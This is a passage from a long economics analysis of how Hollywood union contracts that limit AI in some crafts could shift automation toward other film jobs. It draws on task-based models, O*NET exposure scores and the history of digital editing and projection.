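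In all three cases, when the contract protects A, AI does B, people do A and C, and the film costs $180. The cases differ only in what the studio would have done without the contract.

C can also lose its protection if the price of the new method falls below $80, because the studio can then pay for A by hand, buy the method to do B and C, and spend less than $180 in total. This requires a method that can work from a human-made A, so the risk is greater when the protected task is writing a script than when it is giving a live performance.

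A union premium can also cause automation that would not otherwise happen. Suppose a task costs $45 without the premium and $60 with it, and AI can do it for $50. The premium leads the studio to use AI instead of a person, which saves the studio $10. But the worker's labor is worth only $45 elsewhere, so the economy spends $50 to save $45, a loss of $5. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this inefficient automation.

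The slides for *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2023), an earlier version of the work, include a historical case from research by Samuel Bowles. In the nineteenth century, specialized tinsmiths with strong bargaining power sealed the lids on cans. James Cox developed a mechanical capper partly in response to that power, and canneries introduced it around 1870 and hired unorganized workers to run it. The capper replaced some of the tinsmiths even though it was less productive than they were.

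The premium might matter less for AI than it did for canning, because AI's costs can fall quickly. In the example above, AI becomes cheaper than the worker when its cost falls below $60 with the premium and below $45 without it. The premium brings automation forward by about fifteen months if AI's cost falls by 20 percent a year, and by about five months if the cost halves every year. A premium has a lasting effect only if AI's cost stops falling somewhere between $45 and $60, whereas a ban lasts as long as the union can keep it in the contract.

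### What diversion requires

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's rule, the terms for A don't enter the decision about B, so diversion requires something that connects the two.

Limited capacity for AI projects is the simplest reason that protecting task A would divert automation to task B, but the diversion is temporary. If the studio can complete one project a year, it automates B in the first year when A is protected and in the second year when A is open, so the contract moves the automation of B forward by one year. The difference would be smaller if the studio could hire an outside firm to do the second project. Limited capacity seems most likely to matter in the first few years of a new technology, when unions are first negotiating over it.

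Contracts could also influence which tools developers build. Acemoglu and Restrepo take as given which tasks new technology can do, but a developer has less reason to build a tool for a task that its customers can't automate. The mechanical capper shows how a group's bargaining power can attract inventors. But a few hundred thousand film workers are a small market for companies that sell general text generators to nearly everyone who writes, so the screenwriters' limits are unlikely to make those companies work on storyboards instead. Contracts could more plausibly influence specialized film software that only studios would buy, such as a tool that turns scripts into shot lists.

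Protection could even slow the development of tools for open tasks, which is the opposite of diversion. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data from tasks firms have already automated helps expand the range of tasks they can automate next. If automated script drafting would have produced data that improved storyboard software, keeping people on scripts delays that improvement.

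Automating one task can also affect wages in others. The displaced workers compete for other tasks they can do, which pushes down pay for those tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these ripple effects. A contract that protects one task prevents this fall in pay, which can lead the firm to automate another task instead. Suppose AI can do B for $55 instead of $30. If the studio automates A, the displaced workers compete for B and lower the cost of doing it by hand from $60 to $50, so the studio keeps people on B. If the contract protects A, nobody is displaced, B still costs $60 by hand, and the studio automates B.

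Protecting one task from automation can also make automating another less attractive. In the two-task model of *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025), automating one task can either lower or raise the cost of having people do the other. When it would raise that cost, protecting the first task keeps human labor cheaper in the second.

For Hollywood's writers and crew, diversion through wages is probably weak. Few screenwriters could take work as concept artists, and the crew's contract sets minimum pay, which cannot fall when more people want the jobs. The effect is more plausible between similar jobs, such as assistant director and production coordinator, or in non-union visual effects work, where pay can fall.

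### How protection can cost open workers jobs

A contract that protects one group's tasks from AI can lower the pay of workers whose tasks are unprotected, even if AI never does those tasks. In the three-task example, protecting A raises the cost of a film from $120 to $180. Suppose the studio would make twelve films at the lower cost and ten at the higher one. The workers who do C, which is not automated, earn $50 a film, so their total pay falls from $600 to $500.

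Acemoglu and Restrepo call the gain that C would have received the productivity effect. Automation cuts costs, firms produce more, and the extra output increases demand for every task that people still do. They set it against two losses for the group whose tasks firms automate. When workers can't move into one another's tasks, the percentage change in a group's average wage is approximately

(1/λ) × output growth − (1/λ) × δ − (extra rent) × δ

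Here δ is the share of the group's work that firms have automated, and λ measures how easily firms can substitute one task for another. The extra rent is the percentage by which the rent in the automated tasks exceeds the group's average. Acemoglu and Restrepo set λ to 0.5 in the 2023 calculations, so the average wage of a group that loses no tasks rises 2 percent for every 1 percent rise in output. Suppose output grows by 1 percent and another group loses 5 percent of its work, in tasks that paid 20 percent more rent than its average. Its average wage gains 2 percent from the growth in output, loses 10 percent because firms need the group for fewer tasks, and loses another 1 percent because the lost tasks were its better-paid ones, for a net fall of 9 percent.

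A make-up artist, whose work AI can't do, might prefer that studios automate scripts, provided that people still act in the films, because studios could use the savings to make more films. If studios made the same number and kept the money, neither automating scripts nor protecting writers from automation would affect the artist.

### When tasks depend on one another

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, tasks affect each other through demand and wages, but doing one task doesn't make a machine any better or worse at another. Several recent models drop that assumption, and shared protection tends to be more likely in them.

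Tasks in a job can be linked through quality. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) assumes that the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. A machine that takes over one task also leaves the worker more time for the others. Suppose the quality of each task a worker does equals the share of the day spent on it. A worker who splits the day evenly between two tasks produces quality of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If a machine does one task at quality 0.4, the worker can spend the whole day on the other, and the product's quality rises to 0.4. If the machine does both tasks, quality falls to 0.16. The employer gains from automating one task, even though the machine does it worse than the worker did, but not from automating both.

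Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable. They conclude that scores that count how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do will overstate job losses when those tasks depend on one another. For a protected writer, AI that handles research could leave more time for dialogue and make the writer more valuable to the studio. The result fits tasks within one person's job better than tasks divided among crafts, because time saved on concept art doesn't free up the camera operator.

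The need to check AI's work also links tasks together. In the step-by-step production model of Demirer and colleagues, a person must check AI's output, but AI can do several neighboring steps in a row with one check at the end. On average, this chain takes the time needed to check the last step divided by the probability that AI gets every step right, since the worker has to start again after a failure. In an example with three steps, the first takes 25 units of time either by hand or to check, and AI gets it right 95 percent of the time. The second takes 6 by hand, and AI gets it right only 30 percent of the time. The third takes 8 by hand or 4 to check, and AI gets it right 90 percent of the time. If the firm assigns each step separately, people do the first two and AI does the third, which takes 35.4 units in total. If AI does all three with one check at the end, the total falls to 15.6,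 so the firm gives AI even the second step, which it usually gets wrong.

The position of a protected task can matter more than its size. If a contract requires a person to do the middle step, AI can't run the chain from the first step to the third, and the firm goes back to using people for the first two. Protecting 6 units of work therefore preserves another 25. Requiring a person for the first step has the same result, because AI is too unreliable at the middle step to be worth using there unless it also does the first. But if the contract protects only the third step, AI does the first two in a chain that ends with a check on the second. That takes about 12.3 units, compared with 31 by hand, so the contract preserves only the third step.

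A human step can also stop AI from taking work on either side of it. Demirer and colleagues describe four steps, two of them easy for AI and two hard. When easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI. When the two easy steps are next to each other, one check covers both, so AI takes them. A rule that put a required human task between two easy ones could therefore protect all three. But in the same model, small improvements in AI may change nothing for a long time and then suddenly make it worthwhile for AI to do a much longer chain of steps, so unprotected jobs that seem safe beside a protected one could be lost quickly. The calculations assume that checking a long chain takes no more time than checking its last step, which seems optimistic for a film sequence with many possible continuity errors.

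Fixed costs can also connect tasks. Banerjee and colleagues spread the cost of developing an AI system over the number of times an employer uses it. Suppose a studio spends $55 to set up a system that can do task A or task B for $10 each. If the contract allows AI for both tasks, the system costs $75 and replaces $160 of labor. If the contract protects A, the whole setup cost falls on B, where AI would cost $65 against $60 for labor, so the studio leaves both tasks to people. The effect disappears if the studio can rent a ready-made system and pay only for what it uses.

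The tasks in a job can be linked by the work itself or by the contract. A Princeton summary of a talk on AI and jobs lists several reasons tasks stay together, including the need to coordinate actions and the difficulty of measuring each task's result separately. In Garicano and colleagues' model, when tasks are strongly bundled, AI improves the worker's performance but doesn't replace the worker. A union could try to create the same protection by contract, for example by requiring that the artist who meets the director also produce the drawings.

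These models all describe choices inside a firm, whereas *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) includes competition between firms. It distinguishes AI's skill at particular tasks from its ability to coordinate with other AI agents. In its example, human employment falls gradually if AI gets better at tasks while firms still mix people and machines. If AI gets better at coordinating, firms with no human workers can suddenly become cheaper than firms made up of people. In one illustration, all twelve human specialists lose their jobs at a single threshold.

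Competition from non-union companies is a serious problem for the idea that contract lines determine the order of automation. A contract binds only the studios that signed it, and its task boundaries can protect jobs only while those studios stay in business. If a new company without a union contract can make a similar film for $100, it can undercut a studio that spends $180 under the contract, and the studio's writers and crew could lose their work at the same time. The paper presents its examples as scenarios, not forecasts. Audiences may not accept a film without human actors as a substitute, and copyright may limit what the new company can own.

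### Why a union might accept the technology

So far the task boundaries have been fixed, but unions choose what to ask for and what to give up. In Dowrick and Spencer's *Union Attitudes to Labor-Saving Innovation* (1994), that choice depends mainly on how much the demand for labor rises when labor becomes cheaper. A tool that makes each worker 10 percent more productive reduces the cost of getting work done, but it increases employment only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. With an elasticity of 0.4, employers want about 4 percent more work done and need about 6 percent fewer workers. With an elasticity of 1.5, they want about 15 percent more work done and hire about 5 percent more workers.

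A union in a single firm often faces elastic demand, because the new tool helps the firm take business from its competitors. An industry-wide union can't gain this way, because jobs added at one firm may replace its members' jobs at another. Dowrick and Spencer cite a survey of eight estimates of industry-wide elasticity, six of which are below 0.5. Craft unions also tend to face inelastic demand, because an employer can't easily replace one craft with another. Dowrick and Spencer conclude that opposition is most likely from industry or craft unions where a few employers dominate, and least likely from single-firm unions in competitive industries. Lommerud, Meland and Straume (2006), in *Globalisation and union opposition to technological change*, likewise find that opposing labor-saving technology is rational when demand is inelastic and a union cares much more about jobs than wages.

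The writers' guild fits this description well because it represents one craft and bargains with a group of large studios. IATSE also bargains across the industry, so its acceptance of AI is harder to explain. Dowrick and Spencer's model has only one kind of worker, so it can't represent a union in which illustrators lose while grips gain. A union with many crafts might reasonably trade weak AI terms for a raise that benefits everyone. But even in their model, a union that puts more weight on wages than on jobs can welcome new technology if it can win enough of the gains.

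Unions don't usually oppose new technology. Dowrick and Spencer cite a 1984 survey of British workplaces in which 6 percent of union representatives were strongly resistant to technical change, 27 percent were slightly resistant, and the rest were in favor. Unions may also distinguish between uses of a technology. In the model in *Union Effects on Product and Technological Innovation* (2021), they prefer new products to new processes that save labor. The actors' rule on synthetic performers similarly distinguishes between adding value to a film and making it cheaper.

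A union's decision also depends on what happens after it agrees. Employers usually invest before they bargain over pay, and a union can use the money already spent as leverage, which economists call hold-up. In the model in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2022), workers receive a share β of the revenue left after subtracting the part of the investment that the employer could recover if production stopped. Suppose a film will bring in $100 million, the studio has spent $40 million on it, and β is one half. If the studio could recover all $40 million, workers would get half of $60 million, or $30 million. If it could recover nothing, they would get half of $100 million, or $50 million.

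An employer who expects to be in this position has a reason to buy machines that replace workers and avoid equipment that needs workers to run it. Presidente's model predicts that stronger unions lead to more investment in the former and less in the latter. For a studio, that might mean spending more on video generators and less on soundstages. The studio has this motive to replace crew as well as actors, but protecting one group could weaken its motive to replace the others. If the actors can still stop production, replacing the lighting crew with AI doesn't make the studio safe from a strike. The actors' ban on using certain replicas during a strike therefore gives the crew a little protection that the crew's own contract doesn't.

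Individual workers can undermine a union's choice. In a model by the economist Matthias Fahn, workers who can adopt AI on their own do so even when this leaves both them and their employers worse off. When adoption requires workers' cooperation, they resist most where AI threatens the rents in good jobs. Screenwriters' contract lets them use AI with the studio's consent. If most of them did, the studios could argue in the next negotiation that a screenplay takes less work and should have a lower minimum payment.

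### Whether pay could fall instead

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat the wedge as fixed, but a union might prefer lower pay to losing the work. For the task that costs $60 with a premium and $45 without one, when AI costs $50, the union could accept $49. The studio would save a dollar compared with using AI, and the worker would still earn $4 more than elsewhere. Since both sides would gain, a union and a studio that could bargain freely over pay and jobs should reach this deal. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their results don't apply to models of efficient bargaining, in which the two sides always agree on the right number of jobs.

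They reply that their argument needs only some rigidity in pay. Film contracts have a lot of it. The crew agreement sets minimum rates for three years, and AI's cost can fall a long way in that time. Storyboard artists could not offer to work below the minimum. The union could lower the minimum for threatened crafts at the next negotiation, but it would have to persuade members to vote for a pay cut in exchange for a promise about future hiring. Dowrick and Spencer's model assumes that neither side can make such promises credibly. Pay can adjust more for well-known artists who earn far above the minimum, because a studio can offer them less without breaking the contract.

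If pay does adjust, the order in which AI takes over tasks becomes a misleading guide to who loses from it. A storyboard artist whose rate falls from $60 to $49 keeps the job but loses most of the premium over the $45 they could earn elsewhere, and a count of automated tasks would not show this loss. Further pay cuts would follow as AI became cheaper. Once AI cost less than $45, the artist could earn more elsewhere than by matching its price.

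## What occupational task data show about protected and open work

A limit on AI makes no difference to a task that AI can't do, so it helps to know which film jobs AI could take over before judging whether the writers' contract pushed AI toward the crew. Acemoglu and Restrepo's rule for choosing between workers and machines takes as given which tasks machines can do. Other researchers have tried to estimate what AI can do in nearly every American occupation, and most of them start from the same list of tasks.

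### How O*NET lists tasks

The list comes from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a public database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. O*NET's *Task Statements* contains 18,796 short descriptions of what workers do, about twenty per occupation. *Task Ratings* contains workers' survey ratings of tasks in 911 occupations. The ratings cover importance on a scale from 1 to 5, relevance (the percentage of workers whose job includes the task) and frequency. A task is *core* if its relevance is at least 67 percent and its average importance is at least 3. All other tasks are *supplemental*.

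Most researchers use these ratings to weight the tasks, because a simple average would count a task that fills every morning the same as one that comes up twice a year. They choose different weights. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, multiply importance by relevance. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, use the survey answers to estimate the share of working time each task takes. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, use a simple average.

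### From routine tasks to exposure scores

This research builds on a 2003 paper in which the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided tasks into routine and non-routine, and into cognitive and manual. Routine tasks follow rules that a programmer can write down. The economists argued that computers replace workers in routine tasks and make workers more productive in non-routine ones. In film, checking time codes is routine and cognitive, and rigging a light in an unfamiliar building is non-routine and manual. Writing a screenplay is non-routine and cognitive, so their argument implied that computers were unlikely to replace screenwriters.

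Carl Frey and Michael Osborne later turned the idea into a forecast, rating 702 whole occupations and putting 47 percent of US jobs at high risk of automation. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn then looked at the tasks within those occupations, and by Gupta and Kumar's account, the estimates for rich countries fell to between 9 and 14 percent. Many of the jobs at risk included some work that was hard to automate.

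Large language models changed which jobs seemed vulnerable. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each O*NET task takes without lowering its quality. An occupation's *exposure* is the weighted share of its tasks that pass this test, whether or not anyone uses AI for them. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 percent of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and that for 19 percent of workers at least half were. Exposure was highest in well-paid jobs that require a degree.

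Earlier measures had found nearly the reverse. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had AI models score about 19,000 O*NET tasks on general traits, such as how much training data exists and how much unwritten know-how the task requires. His index has a correlation of 0.72 with Eloundou's, but no positive relationship with the indices that researchers built before language models. A film union that used the older indices in 2015 to decide which members needed protection might well have passed over its writers.

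Since 2025, researchers have also measured what people use AI for. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues matched 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot to O*NET work activities. In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published a measure called observed exposure. A task counts if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks Claude completes on its own count in full, and tasks where it only assists count half. Language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33 percent.

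Measures based on use still depend on the researchers' assumptions. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) assumes that AI could complete 80 percent of the work in the top 5 percent of tasks by Claude use, 70 percent in the next 5 percent, and 60 and 50 percent in the two groups after that. Mouchel and colleagues point out that in Anthropic's measure, a task that Eloundou's raters scored at zero can't count as exposed, however often people use Claude for it.

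Data on AI use are especially weak for film. A task counts in Anthropic's data only if it appears at least 100 times in a sample of about four million observations. The United States had only 43,500 film and video editors in 2024, so some of their tasks may be too rare to reach that threshold. Data on Claude use also leave out concept art that illustrators make with image generators.

### Building a score for film editors

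In the most common version, raters give each task a value, β, of 1, δ or 0. A task gets 1 if a language model alone could halve the time. It gets δ, usually set to one half, if that would take additional software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 if AI can't halve the time at all. An occupation's exposure is then

exposure = Σ (task's weight × task's β)

where the weights add up to 1.

O*NET's *Film and Video Editors* lists 22 tasks. A reader could rate them roughly as follows, although professional raters might differ on several.

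| Kind of task | Examples from the list | Number of tasks | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and programming | Studying scripts; programming graphic effects | 2 | 1 |
| Working with footage and sound | Selecting shots; trimming segments; checking time codes; piecing together a soundtrack | 15 | ½ |
| Working with people | Supervising other editing staff; holding screenings; conferring with the director | 5 | 0 |

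With equal weights, the score is (2 × 1 + 15 × ½ + 5 × 0) / 22, or 0.43. Weighting by time changes it little if editors spend most of the day on footage. For example, the score is 0.45 if footage and sound take 80 percent of an editor's time, working with people 15 percent, and reading and programming 5 percent. If working with people took 40 percent and footage and sound 55 percent, the score would be about 0.33.

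The value of δ matters much more. The simple average falls from 0.43 to 0.09 if tasks that need extra software get no credit, and rises to 0.77 if they get full credit. Mouchel and colleagues found the same problem across the whole economy. They had seven AI models rate every O*NET task against the abilities of a 2026 AI system, then adjusted the ratings to fit Claude use. They found fewer exposed workers than Eloundou's index gives at the usual half credit, but more when they counted only what a general-purpose AI system can do alone. They argue that no data can settle how much credit to give.

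Half credit seems right for a national statistic. A studio faces an easier question, because it can check whether software that assembles a good rough cut is on sale. Once it is, the tasks it can do should get full credit, and half credit understates the risk to editors.

VAView's *Film and Video Editors*, a careers page with the same task list, lists conferring with producers and directors as a supplemental task. A researcher who gives supplemental tasks less weight would therefore raise the editors' score by discounting some of the work that AI is least able to do. Many editors might consider their discussions with the director central to the job, since the cut depends on them. Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement*, a note on its Copilot research, similarly warns that an O*NET entry such as "writing reports" leaves out the judgment and expertise needed to write a good one.

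### Film occupations on both sides of the line

Frank and colleagues average Eloundou's task ratings for 923 occupations, with half credit for tasks that need extra software. The occupations below are the closest matches to the main film crafts. O*NET has no entry for grips. The nearest equivalent is riggers, who mostly work outside film.

| O*NET occupation | Exposure score | Main contract term on AI | Where the work happens |
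|---|---|---|---|
| Poets, lyricists and creative writers | 0.875 | Pay parity | Screen |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.536 | Coverage clause, where there is a contract | Screen |
| Film and video editors | 0.500 | Coverage clause | Screen |
| Producers and directors | 0.500 | Ban on AI doing the work (directors only) | Both |
| Camera operators | 0.438 | Coverage clause | Both |
| Sound engineering technicians | 0.429 | Coverage clause | Both |
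| Set and exhibit designers | 0.370 | Coverage clause | Screen |
| Make-up artists | 0.333 | Coverage clause | Set |
| Actors | 0.184 | Consent and pay for replicas; limits on synthetics | Set |
| Lighting technicians | 0.156 | Coverage clause | Set |
| Riggers | 0.000 | Coverage clause | Set |

The three protected occupations have a higher average exposure score (0.52) than the eight open ones (0.35), though an average of three occupations as different as writing, directing and acting doesn't mean much. Writers have by far the highest score and some of the strongest protection.

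Writers have a high exposure score, so if studios automated film jobs in order of exposure, they would start with scripts. With the writers' work protected, they would start with animation, effects and editing. These scores therefore suggest that the writers' contract could change the order of automation, which it could not do if writing were hard for AI. They can't show whether the change would be sorting or diversion.

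Even the writers' place at the top depends partly on δ. Their average of 0.875 over 16 tasks means raters gave at least 12 of the tasks a full point, so writers would score at least 0.75 with no credit for extra software and at least 0.875 with full credit. The editors' average of exactly 0.500, from an earlier list of 23 tasks, requires equal numbers of ones and zeros, anywhere from none to 11 of each. Editors would therefore score between 0 and 0.48 with no credit for extra software, and between 0.52 and 1 with full credit, possibly higher than writers. The case that AI would reach writers before editors is strong if studios rely on general chatbots, but much weaker if they can buy good editing software.

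The scores are also a poor guide to any mainly visual craft. Eloundou's raters considered the language models of early 2023, which could not draw a character or imitate a face. This probably explains most of the actors' low score. The actors' union won limits on digital replicas and synthetic performers, which are not language models. Illustrators, whom O*NET groups with painters and sculptors, score 0.406, which also has little to do with image generators.

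Some of the most exposed open jobs in film may be in the production office. Production accountants and coordinators belong to the crew's bargaining unit, but O*NET has no separate entries for them. Among occupations that may be comparable, payroll clerks score 0.841, bookkeeping clerks 0.783, executive assistants 0.636 and accountants 0.550. If production office work resembles these jobs, the staff who do it are more exposed than the illustrators and set designers who led the public campaign against the crew's AI terms. Production office work also involves a lot of text and numbers, so the 2023 ratings should fit it better than they fit concept art.

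### Screen work and set work

Among the open occupations, effects artists, editors and set designers work mostly at a screen, and their scores average 0.47. Make-up artists, lighting technicians and riggers work mostly with their hands on set, and theirs average 0.16. Camera operators and sound technicians do both and score in between. Where these crafts have union contracts, their coverage clauses are much the same, but the weakness of the clause matters much more to an editor than to a rigger, because a chatbot can't do a rigger's job.

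A low score doesn't make set work safe, though. Raters consider whether AI could do a task and assume the task still needs doing. The riggers' score of zero means a language model can't hang a lamp. But if a studio generates a scene instead of shooting it, nobody has to hang the lamp, and the riggers lose the work even though AI does none of their tasks.

Exposure scores therefore work better for the screen crafts than for the set crafts. The risk to screen crafts depends mainly on how well AI can do their tasks, while the risk to set crafts depends more on whether studios still shoot scenes with people. Sorting and diversion are the main possibilities for screen work, and shared protection is more likely for set work.

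Gupta and Kumar try to adapt exposure scores to AI agents that can carry a piece of work from start to finish. They argue that such agents threaten whole jobs because they remove the need for a person to coordinate the remaining tasks. Their score gives each task a coverage factor for how far an agent could finish it without handing it back to a person. The factor falls by 40 percent if the task requires physical presence and by 25 percent if it requires negotiation or emotional engagement. They apply the score to 236 occupations in fields such as finance, law and office work, but to none in film. Riggers would probably still score as safe, because the score is based on the workflow within one occupation, while the threat to riggers comes from a change in how the studio makes the film.

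### Whether unions cover the most exposed occupations

In the wider economy, unions mostly represent people in less exposed jobs. Frank and colleagues found that computer and mathematical occupations have the highest average exposure score of any broad occupational group, at 0.741, followed by office and administrative support at 0.602 and business and financial operations at 0.524. Unions represent very few workers in computing and finance, as the Axios figures showed.

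American unions are much stronger among teachers, police officers and firefighters. Elementary school teachers have an exposure score of 0.303, police patrol officers 0.250 and firefighters 0.133. Unions also have a long history in the building trades, where electricians score 0.143 and carpenters 0.138. Construction and extraction is the least exposed broad occupational group, at 0.069.

Measures from 2026 also show higher exposure in better-paid jobs. Anthropic found that the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure earned 47 percent more on average than the 30 percent with none. Of the most exposed workers, 17.4 percent had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed. Mouchel and colleagues changed Eloundou's method mainly by adding evidence about current AI systems and adjusting to Claude use, and both changes moved exposure further toward high-wage jobs.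 Few workers in these jobs have a union contract, except in some professions such as teaching and nursing.

Government office work is probably the largest exception. Court and municipal clerks score 0.683 and interviewers for government benefits 0.676, and unions represent a far larger share of public-sector workers than of private-sector workers. At least while AI can't do electrical wiring, a task boundary in a city clerks' contract might matter more than one in an electricians' contract.

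Most workers highly exposed to AI have no union, so AI would take over nonunion work first even if no contract limited it. A national comparison of union and nonunion jobs could therefore be misleading. Screenwriters, unusually, have both a very high exposure score and a contract that removes most of the savings from using AI. Their case is useful for testing whether a contract can limit AI's use, but it is a poor guide to how often contracts do so.

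### What the scores can't settle

Contract classifications and O*NET occupations don't match well. O*NET groups screenwriters with poets and lyricists, and directors with producers, most of whose work isn't covered by any guild's AI rules. Its category for film and video editors includes television news editors, whose daily work may be very different from that of feature film editors. Assistant directors and production coordinators would make one of the cleanest comparisons in film, but neither job has its own entry.

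Small differences in scores also mean very little. Effects artists and animators have only 14 tasks, so changing one rating from one half to 1 raises their score by 0.036, which equals the gap between them and film editors.

The choice of rater can make a much larger difference. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) had nine AI models rate 44 kinds of task in 25 groups of British occupations, using the same instructions. The share of jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on the model. The models' rankings agreed much better, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. Newer and older models from the same company disagreed about as much as models from different companies. The order of film jobs is therefore more reliable than any single score, and large gaps, such as the one between writers and riggers, are more reliable than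 small ones. The order could still be wrong, because all the models could share a bias.

Jobs also change faster than the task lists that describe them. *Data sources for Film & Video Editors*, on the government careers site My Next Move, dates the film editors' task statements to 2020. The list still includes verifying key numbers, which manufacturers print along the edge of film stock, but not prompting a video generator or checking generated footage for errors. If editors now spend part of the week on such work, a score built from the 2020 list leaves out tasks that AI created and may therefore overstate how much of the job AI could take over.

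Exposure doesn't predict adoption, and this is the most important limit of the scores. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticize exposure measures for ignoring the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether and how quickly firms use a technology. A union contract is one of these factors, and so is the price of the machine. Exposure scores include neither that price nor the worker's pay, the two amounts compared in Acemoglu and Restrepo's rule. In an example from Anthropic, Eloundou's raters gave the highest exposure score to authorizing drug refills, which a language model could plausibly speed up, but Anthropic had not observed anyone using Claude for it.

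This gap between theory and use could in principle help measure the effect of contracts. If the writers' contract limits AI use, studios should use AI for screenwriting much less than the score of 0.875 suggests, and less than publishers or advertising agencies use it for other kinds of writing. To test this, a researcher would need to separate screenwriters under the contract from other professional writers, but the O*NET categories don't do that. A writer who uses Claude under the contract, with the studio's consent, would look the same in the data as a novelist using it at home.

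## How earlier computerization changed film crew jobs

Between about 1980 and 2015, film crews went through several rounds of computerization, which changed how people edited films, showed them in cinemas, made visual effects, and recorded pictures and sound. Some of the results are on record, and they help show what happens after an employer buys the machine, which exposure scores can't.

Union insiders told TheWrap that the 2024 crew contract acts early to prevent a repeat of what happened with computer-generated effects, when a new technology produced a large non-union workforce. Their view implies that earlier contracts failed mainly because they didn't cover the new tasks, which a clause covering AI operators would fix. Such a clause will help much less if those contracts failed because employers could cut the old jobs anyway.

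### Digital editing

Editing on film was slow physical work. The editor chose the shots, cut the film and joined the pieces. An assistant matched the picture to the separately recorded sound, labeled each piece and kept track of everything left over. Apprentices did the simplest jobs, such as splicing and filing.

In the 1980s, systems such as Montage and EditDroid let editors work on videotape copies, which they could rearrange without cutting anything. *Labor's stake in the electronic cinema revolution* (Nielsen, 1990) quotes Jim McGee, a post-production supervisor, who said in 1985 that his company could edit a 90-minute show in three or four days instead of three weeks. A computer indexed every scene and measured the length of every shot, so nobody had to search for strips of film or count frames. During the 1990s, most Hollywood films moved to fully digital editing.

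The editors' contracts covered editing on tape as well as on film. IATSE's president declared in 1981 that the union would keep control of programs at the major studios whatever format they used. But the contracts set lower pay for editing on tape than on film. The New York editors' local tried to equalize the two rates, which risked sending producers to a rival union, the National Association of Broadcast Employees and Technicians (NABET).

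The lower rate for tape probably didn't matter much to the pace of change, because producers would have had a strong reason to switch even at equal rates. Suppose an editor earned $1,000 a week on film and $800 a week on tape. Three weeks of film editing would cost $3,000, and four days of tape editing would cost $640. At equal rates, the tape editing would cost $800, so the time saved accounts for $2,200 of the $2,360 difference.

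Tape editing also caused a dispute between IATSE's film editors and sound technicians, who both claimed the work because it combined picture and sound in one process. The union's president backed the editors. The sound technicians' local in Hollywood responded by blocking a state-sponsored program that would have trained editors to use the new systems. The union eventually put most of the people involved in one local. According to *The Motion Picture Editors Guild Treatment of the Film Sound Membership* (Andriano-Moore, 2020), all post-production sound roles merged into the Editors Guild, IATSE Local 700, in 1998.

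Nielsen expected directors and producers to do more of their own cutting and to demand smaller editing staffs. Editors seem to have fared better, since tens of thousands still had the job in 2024. In a 2024 New York Times article republished by Artdaily, the network television editor Thomas R. Moore said he spent about a week and a half on an episode's first cut, then two to three weeks on changes the director, producers and network wanted. Picture editors in this kind of work typically earned $125,000 to $200,000 a year. McGee's three or four days were for a different kind of show, so the comparison is rough, but producers seem to have used some of the time computers saved for more footage and more versions.

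Assistants and apprentices are harder to track because the federal occupational survey doesn't count them separately from editors. Computers removed the tasks apprentices used to learn on. Someone who splices film all day is in the room when the editor and director argue about a scene, but someone who loads footage onto a computer can do it at night after both have gone home. A studio could therefore keep the same number of assistants and still train fewer editors. Rules about pay or jurisdiction would not prevent this loss, which would not appear in job counts.

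Crew members can also lose health coverage when work gets faster. Andriano-Moore reports that union members used to qualify with 300 paid hours in six months. The requirement rose to 400 hours in 2009 and to 600 in 2013. An assistant whose only job in six months was ten weeks at 50 hours a week would have had 500 hours, enough to qualify in 2012 but not in 2014. If a new tool had shortened the job to seven weeks, the assistant would have had 350 hours and would not have qualified in either year.

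### Digital projection

Projection is the best-documented of the four changes, and projectionists once had more power than almost any other film workers. Nielsen describes how IATSE claimed jurisdiction over projectionists in the 1910s because its stagehands were losing jobs as live theaters became cinemas.

Grips, editors and the rest of the crew also gained from the projectionists' ability to stop a film from being shown. By 1935 IATSE had lost most of its studio members after a failed strike over sound technicians. The union threatened to call the projectionists out on strike, which could have closed theaters, and won an agreement that forced 12,000 production workers to rejoin. The threat depended on the studios owning theaters, so it became much weaker when the major studios lost theirs after 1948.

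Most of the projectionist's work disappeared before computers arrived. Projectionists used to run two machines, switch between them every 20 minutes when a reel ended, and keep adjusting the carbon rods that produced the light. Xenon bulbs, which spread in the late 1960s, needed no adjusting. In the mid-1970s cinemas began to use platters, which hold a whole film as one enormous reel, so nobody had to change reels and a projectionist could start a film and leave.

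For a while, contracts and licensing laws still reserved the job for projectionists. Members of IATSE's Local 306 in New York told Slate in 2010 that the city had shortened the licensing exam from 100 questions to 40, and that theater managers had begun to pass it and run the projectors themselves. The local also let cinema chains hire fewer projectionists, until one person could look after a 12-screen multiplex. Local 306 had 3,000 members at its peak in the 1940s and 1950s, and 400 by 2010. Pennsylvania had stopped licensing projectionists, and Pittsburgh City Paper reported that the Pittsburgh local shrank from 150 projectionists in 1997 to 45 some years later.

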